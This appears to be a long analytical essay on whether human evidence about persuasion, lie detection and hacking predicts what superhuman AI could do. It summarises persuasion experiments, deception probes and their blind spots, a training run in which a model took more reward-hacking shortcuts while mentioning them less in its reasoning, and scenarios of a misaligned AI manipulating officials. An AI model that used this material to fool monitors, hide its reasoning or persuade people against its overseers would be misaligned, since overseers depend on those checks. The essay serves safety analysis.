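In the 1970s, the British media blamed brainwashing when young people joined the Unification Church. The sociologist Eileen Barker tested this explanation by following more than a thousand people who attended the church's residential workshops around London in 1979 (*Stepping out of the ivory tower*, 2011). Ninety per cent didn't join. Most of those who did join left of their own accord within two years, so fewer than five in every hundred guests stayed longer than that.

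The conditions strongly favoured the recruiters. The guests had agreed to come, they spent the weekend cut off from the outside world, and they could hardly talk to each other without a member present. Still, 10% is a good result from one weekend for a movement that needs only some recruits.

A few people go much further. Barker, in *In God's Name*, also describes a well-educated woman she calls Amy, who went to prison for her part in an attempted hijacking. Amy had joined a religious movement through its yoga classes. Over time the movement separated her from her family and friends, and at a remote training centre in South America a trainer kept her short of food and sleep, humiliated her and sexually abused her. She believed the movement's guru spoke to her in dreams, but he had almost certainly never heard of her, let alone talked her into the hijacking. Being better with words than any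 guru wouldn't give an AI control over what its listeners eat or whom they see.

In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) found that Hitler's speeches made almost no difference to the Nazi vote, although he is the usual example of a speaker nobody could resist. They used data on his 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, which drew at least 4.5 million people in total, and compared the change in the Nazi vote in places he visited with the change in similar places he didn't. The exception was the presidential runoff of 1932, when the campaign was very short and one-sided. The method would miss any effect that spread evenly across the country, for example through newspapers, so his oratory may have mattered in other ways. But his visits explain very little of the rise in the Nazi vote from under 3% in 1928 to over 37% in July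 1932.

Control of the radio seems to have mattered more than skill at speaking. According to *Radio and the Rise of Nazis in Prewar Germany*, access to radio reduced the Nazi vote while political news had an anti-Nazi slant. After the Nazis seized the stations in 1933, they wiped out that effect within a month. They can't have become much better speakers in that time. Even with control of the radio, their propaganda worked best on listeners who already shared their views.

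Modern election campaigns are a better guide to how much persuasion usually achieves, because researchers can choose at random whom a campaign contacts. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments from the United States with nine of their own. Their best estimate is that letters, phone calls and doorstep visits have zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Campaigns do change minds in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to go by. They can also change minds months before a general election, but the effect fades before anyone votes. Kalla and Broockman think that by election day voters have heard both sides and settled on their party, so one more message doesn't change their vote.

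In *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier concludes that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail, because people are good at rejecting messages that don't fit what they already believe. A *Book Review* on the site Traditions of Conflict agrees with much of this but argues that Mercier underestimates how well manipulation and deception can work. Both could be right, since manipulation that fails on almost everyone can still ruin a few people.

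So the claim that people can be talked into things is true only in a weak form. Some persuaders have greatly changed what some people believe or do. Those people had usually approached the persuaders themselves, and the persuaders had not only skill with words but also months of contact with them or power over their surroundings. Most attempts to persuade people who haven't approached the persuader have little effect.

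### What AI is better at

Until recently it wasn't clear that AI was better at persuasion than people. *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, a meta-analysis of eight studies with 20,184 participants, found no significant overall difference between language models and humans. Few earlier studies had compared AI with people who had any special talent for persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did that in the four experiments that Clark summarised in his newsletter. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes. The effects below are in percentage points, relative to people who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

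| Human persuaders | How far they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The tournament had 1,154 entrants. The debaters, who included four world champions, were paid for about eight hours of preparation. Even the best human persuader in the first two experiments moved people less than the AI did, by an estimated 9.9 points compared with 13.9.

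The researchers then invited 43 of the debaters back for eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against it, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, and the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, though the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be chance. The 6.0 is higher than the 4.6 in the table because these two figures compare each group only with the AI in the same experiment.

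Limiting the AI to roughly human length and speed worked much better. It had been writing about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. With the limits in place, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take less than two points.

Hackenburg and colleagues favour the explanation that the AI won by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far each group moved people. The researchers can't say why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument a particular listener cares about.

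The ranking premise is therefore true for text chats about policy, where AI already beats the best humans tested so far. Message for message, though, it was only about as persuasive as a very good debater, which is impressive but far from irresistible.

The advantage in quantity can't grow forever, because people have to read the messages. The AI gained about four points by going from 12 claims to 37. On the curve that Hackenburg and colleagues fitted to their results, each tripling of the number of claims adds the same amount, so another four points would take about 115 claims, or one every seven seconds for 14 minutes. At its usual number of words per claim, the AI would be writing about 400 words a minute, faster than most people read. A superhuman AI would probably have to gain its next few points by choosing better arguments, and we can't tell from these experiments how much it could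 gain that way.

The fourth experiment measured what people did with money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21p. The AI's lead was 14.7 percentage points, in a decision where no one could lose more than £1.

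### What makes a model more persuasive?

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of how developers can increase these effects. It ran conversations between 19 language models and 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, varying one factor at a time.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing for training | 1.6 points |
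| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 points |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open-source models) | 2.3 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of the same size | 3.5 points |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 points |

These models did almost as well when they knew nothing about the listener, though people who fear superhuman persuasion often imagine an AI that finds each person's secret weakness. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites another experiment in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. Techniques from psychology didn't help the models much, and those that tried to reframe an issue in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than models with no particular strategy.

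Models become more persuasive as they get larger, but slowly. If the fitted line holds, a model trained with a hundred times the computing power used for the largest models of 2025 would be about three points more persuasive. If superhuman AI is mostly a bigger version of today's AI, we should expect it to be somewhat more persuasive in a short chat, but not irresistible. The larger gains came from how developers train and instruct a model after its main training, and nobody knows how large those gains can get.

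The more persuasive models were also less accurate. When researchers told a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive AI they could build by combining the best settings would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

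The falsehoods don't seem to cause the persuasion. When one model was told to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. More likely, a model pushed to produce more facts gets more of them wrong. Nobody checked the claims in the experiments, but journalists and rivals usually do in a real campaign, where such errors would be a weakness.

Hackenburg and colleagues also mention a possible ceiling. According to influential theories of communication, there are hard psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded. If so, better models would eventually stop becoming more persuasive. The researchers don't locate such a limit, so we can't tell from their study whether a superhuman AI would reach it soon or late.

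### More persuasive than any expert, but of what?

Even the AI that beat every expert in 2026 failed to persuade many of its listeners. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. These were ordinary policies that the debaters had picked because they seemed easy to argue for, and nobody tried to persuade participants to betray an employer or hand over their savings.

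The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect was no longer detectable, and the AI's lead over them was down to 1.5 points. When people got a new chance to give to Save the Children, about four and a half months after the original conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

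The forum post *levels of superpersuasion* ranks hypothetical AIs by how persuasive they are. An AI at a low level persuades about as well as a good car salesman. One at a higher level matches the most charismatic leaders in history, and one above that does so with millions of people at once, choosing what to say to each. The next level is an AI that can make people do things they would never normally do, by means that seem like hypnosis. At the top level, the AI plays a strange noise and your arm moves. The author would be surprised if either of the last two levels were possible.

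The post's main reason is that an AI in conversation sees and controls very little. Two computers can show the same picture while one runs Windows and the other Linux, and an attack that works on one will generally fail on the other. An AI that sees only a person's typed messages has a similarly shallow view of what is going on in that person's mind. Extra intelligence helps it make the most of those messages but can't supply information they don't contain.

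The blogger Scott Alexander gives more weight to the room for improvement beyond the best humans. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he compares Bill Clinton's charm to Usain Bolt's speed. If Clinton were near the limit of what is possible, we would expect many charming people to bunch up just below him, as sprinters would if no one could run faster than 15 miles an hour. Instead, charm seems to tail off gradually, with a few exceptional people at the far end. He thinks it would be "a crazy coincidence" if the most charming person alive were exactly at the limit.

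This is a good argument that an AI could be more persuasive than Clinton, but it doesn't establish by how much. Alexander points out that the speed of light is about ten million times Bolt's best, yet nobody will get near it by running, because human legs can't move anywhere near that fast. Persuasion may be limited first by the listener, who can only read so fast and may not care. Alexander imagines one, two or three steps beyond Steve Jobs, and warns readers not to treat this as a godlike power to hypnotise everyone.

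An AI might be dangerous even if it can't talk everyone into everything. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives the example of an AI that tells an official, with evidence, that a longtime adviser is secretly working against them. An AI that can do this may still be unable to convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, but it could do a lot of damage inside a government. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI could start with the head of an AI company whose products already reach almost a billion people. It could also back many human allies at once and drop the ones who got nowhere.

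An AI that can approach many people is much more likely to find one it can persuade. If one person in a thousand would agree to some harmful request, an AI that asks a million people will find about a thousand helpers. If it has to persuade one particular guard, as in an AI-box game, its chance is one in a thousand. Fraudsters also rely on approaching many people, so their success is good evidence that a superhuman AI could find *someone* to help it, but poor evidence that it could persuade *anyone*. Choosing guards carefully therefore helps only if the AI can't approach the rest of the public.

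### What a short chat with a stranger leaves out

Someone who expects a superhuman AI to be much more persuasive can fairly object that these experiments gave the AI limited means of persuasion. Participants spent a quarter of an hour with an unfamiliar AI they had no reason to trust. It had no voice or face, couldn't offer money or make threats, and in the policy experiments was instructed to persuade by giving information. An AI that had helped someone every day for a year would be far better placed to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, and they list repeated conversations as a question for future research.

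There are already signs of what long contact can do. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points to "AI psychosis", in which people absorbed in a chatbot act very differently from before, and some wreck their lives. The author accepts that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. They resemble cult members more than survey participants, because they are a small, self-selected group in long and intense contact with one source. We don't know how many more people a better AI could draw in.

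Longer contact might also make an AI less persuasive. In *Import AI 414*, Clark describes an experiment in which 1,242 Americans took a quiz while a human or an AI tried to talk them into particular answers. The AI was more persuasive than the humans, but people talking to it became harder to persuade as the quiz went on, and they may have learned to recognise its style. In everyday life people can also end the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many would sit through a dense political argument with a chatbot unless they were paid.

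The experiments also tested models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, that newer ones have since overtaken. But so far, AI seems to be improving much more slowly at persuasion in short chats than at mathematics or hacking. In the 2025 study, the best version of GPT-4o moved people by about 12 points, and in the 2026 study the AI moved them by about 13. The studies used different issues and control groups, so the comparison is rough.

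Under the *dayo* limit, these results imply that a superhuman AI should be able to move opinions by at least 13 points in the same kind of chat with the same kind of person. Anyone who predicts a much larger effect, or predicts that the effect will stay small, needs evidence about longer relationships, richer channels or higher stakes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* notes that most existing evidence concerns public policy and participants from Britain and the United States.

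### When someone argues the other side

In nearly all of these experiments, the listener heard from one persuader and nobody argued the other side, which helps a persuader who is wrong. In the quiz that Clark describes, the AI was better than the humans at leading people to correct answers and to false ones. Participants in the 2026 chats couldn't protect themselves by noticing falsehoods, because their sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost nothing to do with how many of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

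A second persuader can change this. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a language model argue for different answers to a question about a story. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could see only the passages they quoted, with genuine quotations marked. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive, partly by having them draft many arguments and keep the one that another model rated most convincing. The judges became more accurate because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped the other.

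This is a direct counterexample to the idea that more persuasive AI must leave people more deceived, but it used the models of early 2024, and later results are less encouraging. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks with AI judges. Stronger debaters again made the judges more accurate, but only modestly. Debate clearly beat the judge answering alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. In the oversight games of Engels and colleagues, a much weaker judge did little better than a coin toss.

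A second advocate seems to help most when it can point to something the judge can check, such as a line in a story. If a superhuman AI argued about something no human could check, the judge would have to decide from the two arguments alone, and the better debater might win even if it was wrong.

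## If we miss the lies people tell, would we miss a superhuman AI's?

An AI's developers often have only its own word for what it is doing and why, whereas the judge of a debate can sometimes check a quotation. Many people doubt that the developers could tell if the AI lied. They argue that we are notoriously bad at spotting lies, even when the liar is an ordinary person with no gift for it. On this view, a superhuman AI would lie better than anyone, so we would surely miss its lies too.

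The claim that people miss lies is better supported than most claims of this sort. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged whether 4,435 others were telling the truth. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because people tend to believe what they hear. Professionals hardly do better. Curci, Lanciano and colleagues' *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* (2019) cites an average of about 56% for law enforcement officers, and a correlation of only 0.04 between judges' confidence and their accuracy.

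### What the 54% measures

The judges in these experiments had to decide on the spot after a brief encounter with a stranger. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges had received training, knew the speaker or could use an aid such as a polygraph. The communication researcher Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*, adds that the judges had no evidence to check and no way to use the speaker's motives, so they had to go by how the speaker behaved.

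So we do fail when we judge by manner, but the liar's skill isn't the main cause. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) found that judges go wrong mainly because liars and truth-tellers behave so much alike. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) points out that some people seem honest even when they lie, while some awkward people seem dishonest even when they tell the truth. An ordinary liar can therefore fool someone who judges by manner, and a brilliant liar has little left to gain. A brilliant liar could eliminate the four percentage points by which judges beat a coin toss, and perhaps lower their accuracy a few points further by learning to seem more honest than honest people do.

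The a-fortiori argument is sound here. If we can't tell from people's manner that they are lying, we won't be able to tell from an AI's, especially if it only writes and has no face or voice. But this would be just as true of an AI that lied no better than the average person, so the argument doesn't depend on the AI being superhuman.

### How people do catch liars

Levine says that outside the laboratory, people discover most lies afterwards, from evidence unrelated to how the liar behaved. Investigators uncovered Lance Armstrong's doping this way.

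The 54% figure overstates how well we detect lies in one respect, because researchers had asked the participants to look for them. Levine argues that people who haven't been asked to look for lies catch almost none as they hear them. His favourite example is the research assistant who poses as a fellow participant in an experiment, whom the real participants almost never suspect.

People detect lies much better when they can ask questions. Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information*, studied students who might have cheated on a quiz. The quiz was difficult, and the students played it in pairs for cash prizes (Jarrett 2014, *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*). An expert then questioned 33 of them and judged every one correctly. In a second experiment, five other experts conducted 89 interviews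 and were right about whether the student had cheated in 97.8% of them.

The researchers also showed recordings of the interviews to other students, who had no expertise and couldn't ask questions. These students were right 79.1% of the time in the first experiment and 93.6% in the second. Good questions had evidently made the liars easier to recognise.

These experiments involved only six experts and one kind of offence, and other studies of questioning have had more modest results. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, 22 interviewers cleared about 71% of innocent suspects but caught only 40% of guilty ones. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* describes a dispute about questions that a suspect can't prepare for. A meta-analysis reported 71% accuracy with these questions, against 56% for standard interviews. Levine and others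 re-examined the data and found that human judges were only 62% accurate. The 71% average was higher because it included statistical analyses of the transcripts, which were 78% accurate.

Asking the wrong questions can even make lie detection less accurate. In the six experiments in *Diagnostic Utility*, Levine, Blair and Clare found that some questions raised accuracy above 70% and others pushed it below chance. The judges who scored below chance were federal investigators.

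A liar's ability matters much more under questioning than when a stranger is watching. A liar who foresees a question can prepare an answer, and one who knows what evidence exists can avoid contradicting it. If a superhuman AI were better at this than its questioners, we could infer little about their chances of catching its lies from success in catching students who lied about cheating in a quiz.

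### How long do spies last?

Spies inside governments resemble a deceptive AI more closely than laboratory volunteers do. They have to deceive colleagues for months or years, and some of the people around them are employed to catch spies. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences.

| How far they got | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
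|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before passing anything on | 6 | 29 | 19 | 54 (26%) |
| Spied for less than a year | 14 | 10 | 14 | 38 (18%) |
| Spied for one to five years | 23 | 16 | 22 | 61 (29%) |
| Spied for five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 | 56 (27%) |

Of the spies, 44% failed at the start or lasted less than a year, but more than a quarter lasted at least five years. John Walker, who worked with codes in the US Navy, spied for about 20 years.

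The share of long spying careers fell from 37% in the first period to 18% in the last, which Herbig calls heartening. Part of the fall may come from the data ending in 2015, because someone who began spying in 2012 couldn't have reached five years by then. The table also leaves out undetected spies. In *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), Herbig thought it safe to assume that there were some. We can't tell how many, so the record may make spy-catching look much quicker and more reliable than it is.

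Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, looked at how the authorities caught 139 American spies, and were amazed at the "abject stupidity" of many of them. At least 16 telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets, and the FBI, which had intercepted the contact, bought what they had and arrested them. One man told a stranger in a bar, who was an off-duty policeman, that he wanted to sell secrets to the Soviets. Even Walker was caught because his former wife reported him. Nobody had to read a spy's face in any of these cases.

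Aldrich Ames, who sold CIA secrets to Moscow, paid $540,000 in cash for a house while earning $62,000 a year. The FBI was looking for a spy in the CIA by 1987, gave up in 1989, started again in 1991 and identified him only in 1993. If it took that long to catch a man who made such an obvious mistake, a careful spy could presumably last longer, which is what worries Taylor and Snow. This is also the best version of the argument about AI, because in cases like this the liar's ability, or lack of it, often did decide the outcome. An AI that made fewer mistakes than Ames could probably deceive the same investigators for at least as long.

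But the investigators changed over time. In 1978 Congress set up a special court to approve wiretaps in spying cases, so evidence from them would usually stand up at trial. Of the detected spies in Taylor and Snow's data, 23% were caught at their first attempt before the change and 38% after it. Taylor and Snow partly credit the new law, along with more skilful investigators. AI developers have much more intrusive methods than wiretaps.

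### Asking the same question a thousand times

Running many copies of an AI helps its interrogators as well as its guards, because no copy knows what the others answered. A spy would remember the first interview and give consistent answers in later ones.

Repetition can turn a weak test into a strong one if the test's errors are independent. A judge who is right about a single answer 54% of the time would then reach the right majority verdict over 1,001 answers more than 99% of the time. In practice, the errors won't be independent. If something about the model's style makes its lies sound honest, it will probably have the same effect all 1,001 times, as with the people Levine describes who seem honest whatever they say.

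It is more useful to compare copies of a model under different conditions. The MASK benchmark tests a model on the same fact separately with and without a reason to lie. If the two answers differ, the model probably lied under pressure. This doesn't catch a model that tells the same lie both times, as a careful liar would.

### How a probe works

Developers can also look inside. While a model writes, it produces long lists of numbers, its internal activity, and a probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a property such as dishonesty from them. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, train theirs as follows:

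1. Collect about 200 simple statements, such as the fact that the blue whale is the largest mammal.
2. Feed each statement to the model twice as if it were the model's own answer. The first time, tell the model to pretend to be an honest person. The second time, tell it to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the internal activity at one layer of the network, but leave out the last five word-pieces of the statement. The probe then can't go by whether the statement turns out to be true.
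4. Find the weights that best predict, from the recorded numbers, which instruction the model had received.

To use the probe, developers let the model answer normally, average its internal activity over the answer and apply the same weights:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of numbers from inside the model, w·h is their weighted sum and b is a constant. The score lies between 0 and 1 and follows the same curve as the invented formula for breaches. Someone has to choose the score at which the probe raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers.

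Researchers use AUC to compare probes without choosing a threshold for calling an answer a lie. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the human judges in Bond and DePaulo's data would get about 0.56.

Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten collections of lies and honest answers from Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google. A probe trained with the standard pair of instructions averaged 0.689. The best single probe averaged 0.721, and picking the best probe for each collection in hindsight raised the average to 0.797. For example, on one set of lies told under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, so it usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. A probe trained on instructions about that kind of dishonesty scored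 0.697.

They conclude that there probably isn't one signal common to all lies, and that developers should decide which lies worry them most and train probes for those. This is sensible advice if developers can guess what an AI will lie about, but a superhuman AI might choose a kind of lie they hadn't thought of.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, show how badly a probe can do on an unfamiliar lie. They tested Mistral-Small, a somewhat larger model, on four kinds of lie. The middle column below gives the scores of an ordinary probe trained on other material. The last column gives those of a probe trained on half of the same collection and tested on the other half. (The second probe also had the benefit of a follow-up question about whether the model had just been deceptive.)

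| What the model lied about | Trained on other material | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it was a human or an AI | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knew the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answers to questions on dangerous subjects | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knew how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column is encouraging, because something inside the model nearly always separates the lies from the honest answers. It is hard, though, to know in advance what to look for. A probe that scores 0.13 is wrong so consistently that reversing its verdicts would give a good detector, but people would know to reverse them only if they already had examples of the lies they hoped to catch.

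False alarms are a further problem. Earlier probes of this type have flagged fiction, role-play and some completely honest answers. If most answers are honest, even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a probe flags 90% of lies and only 1% of honest answers, and an AI gives a million answers, of which 100 are lies. The probe will catch 90 of the lies but also flag about 10,000 honest answers. Someone would have to investigate over 100 alarms for every lie found.

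### How do we know that a model is lying?

To test a lie detector, researchers need statements they already know are lies. With people this is fairly easy, because the experimenter told them to lie or knows who cheated on a quiz. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that we don't yet have such examples for AI. They care most about strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal.

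Much apparent deception may be closer to a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play has misled its owner, but it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. We could test this by seeing whether it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to evaluate loan applications while being rewarded for bias against certain nationalities and penalised for mentioning nationality. It began describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may just have picked up a habit of writing that way.

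A model may also be playing a part. Researchers often get models to lie by putting them in a fictional scenario, which the model may treat as an instruction to act like a liar, without intending to fool anyone. Natarajan and colleagues trained their probes starting from an instruction to *pretend*, so it isn't surprising if such probes sometimes react to fiction.

Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes, so a model that says opposite things in two conversations may be honest both times. This casts some doubt on the low scores in the Mistral experiment too. Three of the four collections there count an answer as a lie because it conflicts with knowledge the model showed elsewhere. If some of those answers were sincere, the probe was right not to flag them.

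These problems weaken both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, because a probe may score well only by recognising acting, or badly only because the researchers mislabelled the answers. Smith and colleagues suggest several remedies, such as training models to deceive or collecting cases from real use, but expect most of them to run into similar difficulties. They consider one approach sound for current models, which is to check whether the reasoning a model writes before it answers includes a plan to deceive.

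### An accident in training

A model's written reasoning is useful only if it reflects what the model does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which this went wrong. A penalty for shortcuts (ways to get a good grade without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

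During the run, signs of such shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while its use of words about them in its reasoning fell by 61%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to about 46.

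Training penalised mentions of shortcuts, so the model mentioned them less often. It didn't need to be clever or want to hide anything for this to happen. In a similar run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions stayed about as common as before. Developers can therefore keep this advantage by not grading the reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Probes might be vulnerable in the same way if developers trained a model to keep its deception score low.

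A model might also learn to control its reasoning without such an accident. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, controls what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test for it didn't exist yet. A newer and generally more capable model can be worse at this, which is a reason not to assume that an AI's ability to hide its reasoning improves in step with its other abilities.

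### What a superhuman liar would have to beat

We would miss a superhuman AI's lies only if, besides sounding sincere, they survived later checks against the facts, questions put to thousands of separate copies, and an examination of the AI's internal activity. A few spies with ordinary abilities deceived their colleagues for decades, which is some evidence that lies can survive checks against the facts. But no spy's office could record every word he wrote, as developers can with an AI. How much such records would help depends on whether anyone can check the work. Engineers might expose a lie about a bridge's strength by testing the bridge, but a lie about research that no person understood might last much longer.

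The human record can't settle whether probes would work, because no one has ever used one on a spy. The experiments on AI don't settle it either. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral-Small are far weaker than the best models of 2026, and they mostly lied because researchers had instructed, trained or pressured them to. A more capable model might represent its lies more clearly, making them easier to detect, or in ways that no existing probe would pick up. To find out, researchers would have to test probes on stronger models that lie without researchers inducing them to, and would need an independent way to tell when those models are lying.

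## If human hackers get in, can anything be secured against a superhuman AI?

The records and probes that might expose an AI's lies are on computers, so they are of little use if the AI can break in and alter them. Many people expect that it could, because human hackers have broken into banks, hospitals, telephone companies and governments, and a superhuman hacker would be better than any of them. They conclude that no computer would be safe from it.

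This argument has a better-supported premise than the one about prisons. Wealthy countries hold on to nearly all their prisoners, but the American telecoms company Verizon analysed more than 31,000 security incidents for a single annual report. Lacking a body also matters less in hacking than in a prison break, because human hackers mostly work through a computer too. And an AI would often face the same safeguards as human hackers, since it would attack many of the same networks.

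Human hackers get into many systems but fail to get into others. A superhuman AI might fail at those too if humans failed for reasons unrelated to skill, so the success of human hackers doesn't show that nothing can be secured against such an AI.

### Which attackers can a company keep out?

An AI company's most valuable secret is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, ranks the attackers who might steal weights and proposes five security levels to match. The report covers 38 distinct methods of attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It estimates how feasible each method is for each class of attacker.

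*Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes the levels by the attackers they are meant to stop: amateurs at level 1, criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders at level 3, and a hostile state that has made the company a priority target at level 5. A top state attacker may have the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

Level 5 is still a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 requirements for reaching it by 2028 or 2029, starting with buildings, hardware and staff because companies have to plan those years ahead. Until then, the a-fortiori argument works well for AI data centres. If the best human organisations could get into one today, an attacker with more of the same skill could too, even if it weren't superintelligent.

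Reaching level 5 wouldn't show that a system is secure against a superhuman AI either. Level 5 is meant to defend against an attacker with about a thousand experts, but a superintelligence, as Google DeepMind defines it, outperforms tens of thousands. The levels also concern thieves trying to get in, whereas an AI already runs on the chips inside.

### How do attackers get in?

Most attackers are far less capable than a top intelligence agency. Verizon's 2026 report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that software flaws overtook stolen logins as the most common way in, for the first time in the report's 19-year history. The figures below come from summaries by Infosecurity Magazine, OffSeq, Tenable and Passwork, which sells password software.

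| What Verizon measured | Latest figure | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that began with a software flaw | 31% | 20% |
| Breaches that began with a stolen or misused login | 13% | |
| Breaches that involved such a login at any stage | 39% | |
| Flaws known to be under attack that organisations had fixed | 26% | |
| Median time to install a fix fully | 43 days | 32 days |

A stolen password works for anyone who has it. The skill needed to exploit a software flaw varies more. Finding a new flaw may take great skill, but once somebody has shared a tool for exploiting it, a mediocre attacker can use it on everyone who hasn't installed the fix. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers blame the rise in such attacks more on organisations falling behind with fixes than on attackers' use of AI.

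These figures show that many organisations leave known security holes open, often because closing them costs money. Staff have to test each fix, restart the machines and deal with whatever stops working. A small firm may reasonably accept the risk, but a company guarding a dangerous AI could decide to pay for the fixes. The figures don't show how many of the breaches only a brilliant hacker could have managed.

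An exercise by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) comes close to an experiment on how much defenders matter. Its "red team", hackers who attack an organisation with its consent, used the same methods at the same time on a government services body and a water company. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that the team got into the government body through a web application that still had its default passwords. Thousands of false alarms hid the real ones, and nobody responded. The red team eventually read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed.

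The water company's staff caught the first piece of malicious software and took three infected machines off the network after 10, 2 and 20 minutes. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that the water company stopped the attempts from going further, but IntelFusions reports that the red team still took over the main Windows network at both organisations. Both accounts of the exercise may be right if it continued after the defenders had cut off the first machines.

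The attackers were equally skilled in both places, so their skill can't explain why only one organisation reacted. But if IntelFusions is right, even quick defenders eventually lost to human professionals, which supports the a-fortiori argument.

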